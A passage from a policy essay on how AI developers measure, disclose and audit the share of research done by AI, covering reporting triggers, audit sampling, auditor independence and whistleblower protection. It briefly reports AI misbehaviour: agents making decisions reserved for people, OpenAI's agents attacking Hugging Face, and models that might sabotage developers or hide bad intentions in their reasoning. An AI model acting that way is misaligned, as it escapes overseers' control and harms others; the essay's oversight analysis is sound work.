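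American securities law has used this approach since 2003. Companies often advertise an "adjusted" profit that leaves out certain costs and looks better than profit under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP). A public company that publishes such a non-GAAP measure must also show the closest GAAP measure and reconcile the two. In SEC filings, it must give the GAAP measure at least equal prominence and explain why the non-GAAP measure is useful to investors. It can't exclude a cost as non-recurring if a similar one arose in the past two years or is reasonably likely to arise in the next two.

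A developer could reconcile its code share the same way. If it tells investors that AI wrote 85% of its code, it would subtract 15 points for drafts that people edited and 10 for autocomplete to reach a standard figure of 60%.

The SEC's 2020 guidance on performance indicators fits automation figures better than the non-GAAP rules, which cover only financial measures. It applies to figures such as daily active users and staff turnover when companies use them to discuss their results in SEC filings. Under the guidance, companies should define the figure, explain how they calculate it, and say why it is useful to investors and how managers use it. When they change the method, they should consider whether to disclose the reason and the effect, and whether to recalculate earlier figures.

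The non-GAAP rules seem to have helped, but companies adapted. Kolev, Marquardt and McVay (2008) found that the costs companies left out of adjusted profit became more justifiable on average after regulators stepped in, but some companies appeared to start labelling ordinary costs as special items. In 2023 the technology company DXC paid $8 million to settle SEC findings that it had misclassified ordinary expenses as costs of mergers and similar deals, which raised its adjusted profit. DXC neither admitted nor denied the findings.

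A company can reconcile adjusted profit to GAAP, a standard whose details accountants have argued over for decades. AI developers will have nothing to reconcile their own figures to until a regulator defines a standard automation figure.

### Choosing a trigger

A trigger can impose all its duties at one cut-off or increase them gradually as the figure rises, and it can depend on the best estimate or the upper end of the range. To compare these options, suppose two developers have honest acceleration estimates of 2.1 and 1.6. The upper end of each range is 1.37 times the estimate, which makes the ranges about as wide as METR's for Anthropic. Each developer can defend an estimate that is 10% too low by choosing a convenient baseline, and this also lowers the upper end by 10%.

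Under a single cut-off, reaching 2 costs $500 million. Under a graduated rule, each 0.1 costs $50 million, starting from 1.5 for the best estimate or 2 for the upper end.

| Rule | Gain from shading an estimate of 2.1 | Gain from shading an estimate of 1.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at 2, best estimate | $500 million | Nothing |
| Cut-off at 2, upper end | Nothing | $500 million |
| Graduated, best estimate | $105 million | $50 million |
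| Graduated, upper end | $144 million | $96 million |

In the first row, the faster developer avoids every duty by reporting 1.89 instead of 2.1. Using the upper end only moves this temptation to developers with estimates of about 1.5 or 1.6, because the upper end reaches 2 when the estimate is 1.46.

Graduated duties reduce the largest gain from shading to between a fifth and a third of its size. If the chance of detection is 20%, the penalty needed to deter shading falls from $2.5 billion to $525 million for the best estimate or $720 million for the upper end. However, more developers gain something by shading. With a single cut-off, a regulator can concentrate on reports just below the line, but with graduated duties it also has to check reports well above it. Some duties, such as having a shutdown plan, also can't be graduated in the way a delay can.

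The choice between the best estimate and the upper end depends on which mistake lawmakers fear more. Under the lognormal errors implied by METR's interval, a developer with a true pace of 2.1 has a 62% chance of triggering a cut-off based on its best estimate and a 99% chance with one based on the upper end. For a developer with a true pace of 1.6, the chances are 8% and 71%. A cut-off based on the upper end would therefore catch nearly every real crossing but also burden many developers that hadn't crossed.

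Using the upper end of the range would also reward better measurement. If a developer halved its error, its estimate could rise to about 1.71 before the upper end reached 2. The developer could get the same benefit by merely claiming to be more certain, so the rule would have to specify how developers calculate the range. A good compromise would be to use the upper end for light duties, such as more frequent reports, and the best estimate for heavier ones, such as delays.

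### What the current proposals would require

Existing duties cover only part of this. California requires summaries of the risks from internal use, and signatories to the EU's code of practice have committed to sharing safety reports on their models with the European Commission's AI Office. Pistillo and colleagues object that companies' public model reports cover individual models at release and don't show how much research a company has handed over to AI.

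California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, on 16 November 2026. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, they would require developers to disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development, and would let the government limit the use of AI to design AI. The state would set baseline standards instead of leaving them to companies, according to the Governor of California's summary of the plan, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

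The computing requirement will need a careful definition. If agents use 1 unit of computing to plan and write experiments and the experiments then use 20, a developer could report either 1 or 21. A law should require both numbers, because the smaller one could fall as agents become more efficient, even if they direct more of the research.

The recommendations aren't binding and need legislation to take effect, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. The computing disclosure doesn't appear to face organised opposition yet. Anthropic told CalMatters it was encouraged to see the report move the conversation forward on issues such as independent evaluation, which doesn't commit it to supporting the disclosure. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work quickly on incident reporting and shutdown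 powers, but his quoted statement didn't mention automation.

Congress could override a state rule. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in June 2026, would create federal transparency duties similar to California's and block state laws on the "development" of AI models for three years. That ban would probably cover a requirement to report research automation. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported that House Democrats had signalled strong opposition to the draft and that Republican leaders were also sceptical. Democrats have since won majorities in both chambers, and Lau, Frame and colleagues think states may move faster than Congress (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Representative George Whitesides also has an August 2026 bill on monitoring self-improving AI.

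Apollo Research's proposal, by Pistillo and colleagues, is more detailed. A federal standards centre called CAISSI would set up a task force to write a first standard quickly and then update it. Companies would report confidentially to the government, publish the information in documents that state law already requires, or do both, and independent assessors would examine the reports. As well as the tests described above, companies would disclose:

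- automation levels for each category of task, with a flag for any line of research that AI leads throughout;
- how much computing agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and their access to training runs;
- which major decisions, such as starting a large training run, the company reserves for people;
- how often people reject deliberately flawed proposals from agents on those decisions;
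- any case in which an agent made a reserved decision anyway.

Companies can't easily inflate or shrink the list of reserved decisions by splitting tasks, but staff may still approve whatever an agent suggests. The test with flawed proposals is meant to reveal this. Apollo already tests AI companies' monitors, so it might win work under such a standard. That doesn't make the measures worse, but it is a reason to invite competing designs.

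Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft voluntary standards within weeks, according to Inc. Russia. The standards will cover the transparency of automated research as well as monitoring and risk management. A company could ignore them without penalty, although regulators elsewhere could copy their definitions.

### Three objections to mandatory reporting

A reporting standard could lock in a poor measure. If lawmakers had acted in 2024, they might well have required companies to report the share of their code written by AI, a figure that now gives readers little information. The measure would be easier to replace if it were set in a regulator's standard instead of a statute, or if it had an expiry date. But each revision would give companies another chance to lobby for a favourable definition. It is safer to make the duty to preserve raw records permanent and let the headline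 measure change, because the regulator can then calculate the new figure for past years.

Another objection is that disclosure helps rivals go faster, which was Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's assessment. This applies more to methods than to results, since a rival learns little from an acceleration figure of 1.9 but could learn a lot from a table showing which experiments agents run well and how much computing they get. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive measures confidentially, and perhaps combine them into industry-wide totals. Their candidates include AI's part in high-stakes decisions, attempts by AI to subvert research, and how companies divide their computing.

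Publishing only totals does little to protect companies' secrets when few companies report. If two developers use 40 and 60 units of computing for automated research, each can subtract its own figure from the published total of 100 to find the other's. With five developers, each can work out only the combined total for the other four, but a dangerous level of automation at a single developer could go unnoticed in that total. Totals are therefore useful for informing the public, but the regulator still needs each company's figures.

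A developer could publish the headline figure, so that investors can compare it with what the company told them, and file the method and details confidentially. Publishing only broad bands, such as 10–25% and 25–50%, would reveal less, but it would give developers new thresholds to stay just below or get just above.

The third objection is that published figures could intensify a race, because a company that learns its rival has automated more research may automate faster and supervise less. This effect is plausible, though nobody appears to have measured it. A standard measure could make it worse by letting journalists rank companies. But developers already publish impressive numbers when it suits them. Mandatory reports would add the unimpressive ones, and a company that discovers its rivals are further behind than it feared might feel less pressure.

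It might also continue anyway. In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that it wasn't, but the American build-up continued.

Policymakers can reduce the risk by publishing industry totals with a delay and putting safety results, such as the share of planted flaws that reviewers missed, beside any automation figure. They should also avoid penalising the companies that report most carefully. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, judges any intervention partly by whether it would systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories. A rule that imposed duties only on developers with a reliable figure would fail that test, because a developer could avoid the duties by not measuring. Assigning a high default figure to any developer that doesn't measure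 would remove that advantage.

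## Auditing the figure and protecting those who report abuses

A reporting rule can specify what a figure counts, but someone still has to check that the developer counted correctly. An auditor can do much of this checking with ordinary statistics. It is harder to make sure that the auditor has no reason to please the developer, and to learn about choices that left no trace in the records.

### An audit in five steps

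Anthropic's figure for August 2026 makes a good test case. Claude "led" 26% of the company's R&D work, according to ratings by Claude. The company published the figure alongside its plan to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees, as reported by Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. No public audit of the 26% appears to have followed. One could work like this:

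1. Freeze the records. The developer hands over a copy of its task list, logs, messages and ratings before it learns which tasks the auditor will examine, so it can't tidy up the awkward ones.
2. Draw a random sample. The auditor picks 400 tasks by lottery. Tasks that count for more in the figure get a proportionally higher chance of selection.
3. Re-rate the tasks blind. Two people rate each task from the original logs, without seeing the model's rating or each other's.
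4. Compare. A third person settles any disagreements, and the auditor sets the final human ratings against the model's.
5. Publish the error rate, the direction of the errors, and how often the human raters disagreed with each other.

The standard 95% margin of error for a share of 26% in a sample of 400 tasks is 1.96 × √(0.26 × 0.74 / 400), or about 4 percentage points either way. With 100 tasks it is about 9 points, and with 1,600 about 2. The company's total number of tasks hardly matters, so a sample of 400 would be enough whether it has 10,000 tasks or a million. If each rating takes half an hour, rating all 400 tasks twice takes 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time.

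Here is an invented result.

| | People say AI led | People say AI did not lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model says AI led | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Model says AI did not lead | 12 | 284 | 296 |
| Total | 92 | 308 | 400 |

The model's share is 104 out of 400 (26%), and the human share is 92 out of 400 (23%). The model got 36 tasks (9%) wrong, but many of these errors cancelled out. Because people and the model rated the same tasks, the margin of error on the 3-point difference is only about 3 points. The auditor would therefore have weak evidence that the model's share is too high.

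This sample wouldn't settle whether the company was above a legal limit of 25%. The auditor would need about 7,400 tasks to get the margin down to 1 point. The auditor would also need more tasks to estimate a figure for each category of work than to estimate a single total. Epoch AI's list has over sixty kinds of task, so a sample of 400 would include fewer than seven of each on average. If the auditor grouped them into Epoch's six categories and sampled 74 tasks from each, the margin for each category would be about 10 points.

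If the human raters disagree with each other on 10% of tasks, a 9% error rate for the model may mean only that the definition of "leads" is vague. The auditor should then ask for a clearer definition before accusing anyone of inflating the figure.

An auditor who samples only from the developer's task list cannot find work that the developer left off it. To find that work, the auditor has to start from another source, such as computing bills or project calendars, and check whether the work recorded there is on the list. If 10 out of 50 randomly chosen computing jobs are missing from the list, it probably omits a substantial part of the research, even if every rating on it is correct.

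Other automation figures need different checks. To check the share of code written by AI, an auditor can compare a sample of pull requests with the agents' logs. To check a staff survey, she can ask respondents to confirm their answers. An acceleration estimate has no list of tasks to sample, so she would have to test old and new models herself and repeat the calculation under several assumptions.

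### Why the developer's model shouldn't be the only rater

If Claude re-rates the same tasks, it will probably repeat many of its mistakes. Agreement between the two sets of ratings would show that Claude is consistent, but not that its ratings are correct. The developer could also shift the ratings, because it trains the model and writes the instructions.

Outside evaluators have also run into the limits of AI raters. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers, two of them from METR, investigated. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), their report acknowledged that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' outputs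 were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

People can't read everything that tens of thousands of agents do, so it is probably best to combine model and human ratings. The model rates every task, people re-rate a random sample, and the auditor uses that sample to correct the total. In the invented example, the corrected figure is 23%, with a margin of about 3 points. The human ratings alone would give the same figure with a margin of about 4 points. A model from another company could provide another check with little extra work, but models trained on similar data may make similar mistakes.

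### What happened when Gujarat stopped plants from choosing their auditors

An audit can follow all five steps on paper and still be worthless if the auditor wants the developer's business. The best evidence comes from pollution regulation in the Indian state of Gujarat, where highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly environmental audit but each plant hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which economists working with the state regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system for two years.

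| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central pool, 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Little oversight | Unannounced repeat measurements of 20% of readings |
| Pay for accuracy | None | In the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
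| Auditors' particle readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as over the legal limit for particles in boiler exhaust, but repeat measurements showed that 59% were over it. The repeat measurements showed no cluster just under the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), so the plants weren't simply cleaning up just enough to comply.

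Plants were also paying well below the estimated 40,000 rupees that a proper audit cost for a typical plant in the study. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often didn't take all the measurements. Gujarat already barred auditors from working for the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their licence for false reports, but these rules evidently weren't enough.

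Across all pollutants, auditors in the usual system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the plants in the reformed one, so the improvement didn't come just from using more honest firms. The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly through reductions at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

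The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements or accuracy pay mattered most. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Pollution is easier to audit than automation, because a second team can measure the same thing at the same chimney, while a second team of raters given the same frozen records may disagree about what it means for AI to lead a task.

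Even so, a regulator could copy most of the design. It could collect a fee from every large developer, use the money to pay auditors, and assign them by lottery from a list of qualified firms. For each audit of 400 tasks, a second firm could re-rate 80 of them. But few firms are qualified, so the lottery might not have many names in it.

### How AI audits compare

Developers currently choose who reviews them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. These criteria are sensible but limited, because an evaluator needs access to the company's models and staff, and usually wants that access again next year. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, but it does use free tokens, and a company that can withdraw access has influence even over an evaluator it doesn't pay.

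There is no evidence that this has made METR lenient. METR openly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report, which a less secure evaluator might have hesitated to do. In *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the problem is partly money, because nobody has settled who will pay evaluators or how they will support themselves.

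METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), its first review of this kind, shows what a friendly arrangement can and can't achieve. The review examined whether AI models might sabotage Anthropic, not how much research they did. Anthropic gave METR its unredacted report and answered a checklist of questions about the models. It first said that training had put negligible pressure on a model's written reasoning. Such pressure could teach the model to hide bad intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that its claim might be wrong, and revised its report.

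METR had less success in checking what Anthropic told it. It couldn't directly verify the company's estimates of effective compute. It also wanted to interview employees who hadn't seen the checklist answers. Anthropic asked for volunteers on Slack, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the answers. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and made no changes. METR agreed that the risk was low, but said publicly at the time that its practices wouldn't hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

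### Who decides what the public sees

In September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that both companies were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October because they feared that trade secrets would leak, and that they had discussed having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

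Anthropic's terms had improved by 15 October. It had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices. METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted information. Newer evaluators get less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

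The right to dispute redactions is valuable, but readers still can't check the redacted evidence, as METR's November assessment showed. An auditor of an automation figure could avoid many redactions by publishing only the sample size, error rate and margin of error, which reveal almost nothing about how the research works.

Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish. This makes sense for a security hole that an attacker could use, but a false automation figure carries no such danger. A delay would give the developer time to publish a corrected figure first and dismiss the audit as outdated.

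### Where the embedded evaluators stand now

Outside testing used to start shortly before a model's release, as Apollo Research notes in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). An automation figure describes work done months earlier, so evaluators who work inside a company are much better placed to check it, if that is part of their job.

On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says Apollo will send six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

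| Company | Evaluator | What it examines | A limit on its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to model architecture |
| Anthropic | SecureBio | The August Risk Report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their developers' control | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
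| OpenAI | METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the monitoring of its models | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| OpenAI | Transluce | OpenAI's tests of its models' alignment | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes four projects at OpenAI, none of which appears to cover the company's automation figures. Nobody outside OpenAI is therefore due to check its success rates or its figure of 5.7 agent workdays. METR's work at Anthropic covered the pace of progress, which is different from re-rating the tasks behind the 26% figure.

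Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's terms fall short of the employee-level access that Anthropic pledged and Sam Altman promised to match. He still welcomes the projects and calls the evaluators good choices. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire may do excellent work, but the possibility that OpenAI might one day buy it raises doubts about its independence as an auditor.

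OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. The claim "AI led 26% of our research tasks in August" is specific enough to treat in the same way, so adding automation figures would not require a new kind of contract.

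### What the law requires auditors to check

No American law yet appears to require an audit of an automation figure. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest because it provides for independent audits of large developers. Those audits check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, so an auditor would need to examine an automation figure only if the framework depended on one. Anthropic's policy has a trigger based on the company's pace of progress, which gives an auditor a reason to ask how the company measured that pace. A developer could avoid that question by removing such triggers from its framework.

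Two California bills introduced in 2025 address AI auditing, though neither mentions automation figures. SB 813, as introduced, would let the state approve private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and certified developers would gain some protection in lawsuits. These bodies would compete for developers' business, so Gujarat's experience suggests that the state would need to check their work. AB 1405, as introduced, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report misconduct by them, but it would not require developers to hire an auditor.

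The White House Accord of 29 September is voluntary. Its signatories pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. OpenAI describes its part of the pledge as covering "our safety controls". A company could keep the pledge in full without anyone outside it looking at its automation figures.

### What staff know that an audit would miss

An analyst might calculate an automation share of 31%, and her manager might then ask for a version that excludes the most automated team. The company then files 24%. If the frozen records contain only the task list for the second version, an auditor could re-rate 400 tasks and find no errors. The analyst, however, knows about the first version and why it was changed.

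Staff may also know which conversations nobody recorded, or that managers told people to approve agents' work without reading it. An auditor can look for such problems by interviewing staff at random instead of asking for volunteers. If 20 people worked on a figure, three know about a problem, and the auditor interviews eight, she has about an 81% chance of speaking to at least one of the three. Random selection also gives those who report a problem some protection, because being interviewed wouldn't identify anyone as a complainant.

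OpenAI's arrangements make such conversations difficult. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Under terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may, however, say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. HeadTopics adds that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack.

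In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. CNBC reports that OpenAI disputed his account. Whichever account is correct, the firings will probably make employees who know about them more hesitant to contact an auditor.

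### Who has legal protection

California's SB 53 has protected some whistleblowers at AI developers since January 2026. They can report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. But the whistleblower protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so they may not cover the analyst who calculates the automation share.

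A more general California law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to the government, but a false automation figure doesn't necessarily break a law. In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered reports of AI Act breaches since August 2026. Giving the European Commission misleading information is a breach, so someone who reports a false figure sent to the Commission should have a stronger claim to protection.

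In the United States, securities law offers the best protection to employees who report figures that are too high. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders, and Anthropic became a public company in November. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. For an $8 million settlement, as in the DXC case, that would be $800,000 to $2.4 million. An employee who knows that a figure is too low is in a weaker position, because investors may have lost nothing.

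Confidentiality agreements can't lawfully stop employees from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. A 2016 federal law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to the government to report a suspected violation of law. Neither rule clearly covers telling a private evaluator that a figure is misleading, so an employee who is unsure what is protected may say nothing.

Equity also discourages people from reporting abuses. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after journalists reported them. Even without such terms, an employee who is due to receive $1 million of shares only if she stays would lose them if she were fired. If she already owns another $5 million of shares, news that lowers the price by 2% would cost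 her a further $100,000.

Lawmakers could close much of the gap by protecting anyone who reports a false automation figure, whatever their job, and by letting them lawfully give the evidence to a designated auditor. Developers would reasonably worry about leaks, but requiring the auditor to keep the evidence secret would address most of that concern. Some employees would mistake a generous but disclosed definition for fraud, so the auditor can compare the complaint with the frozen records before anyone makes a public accusation.
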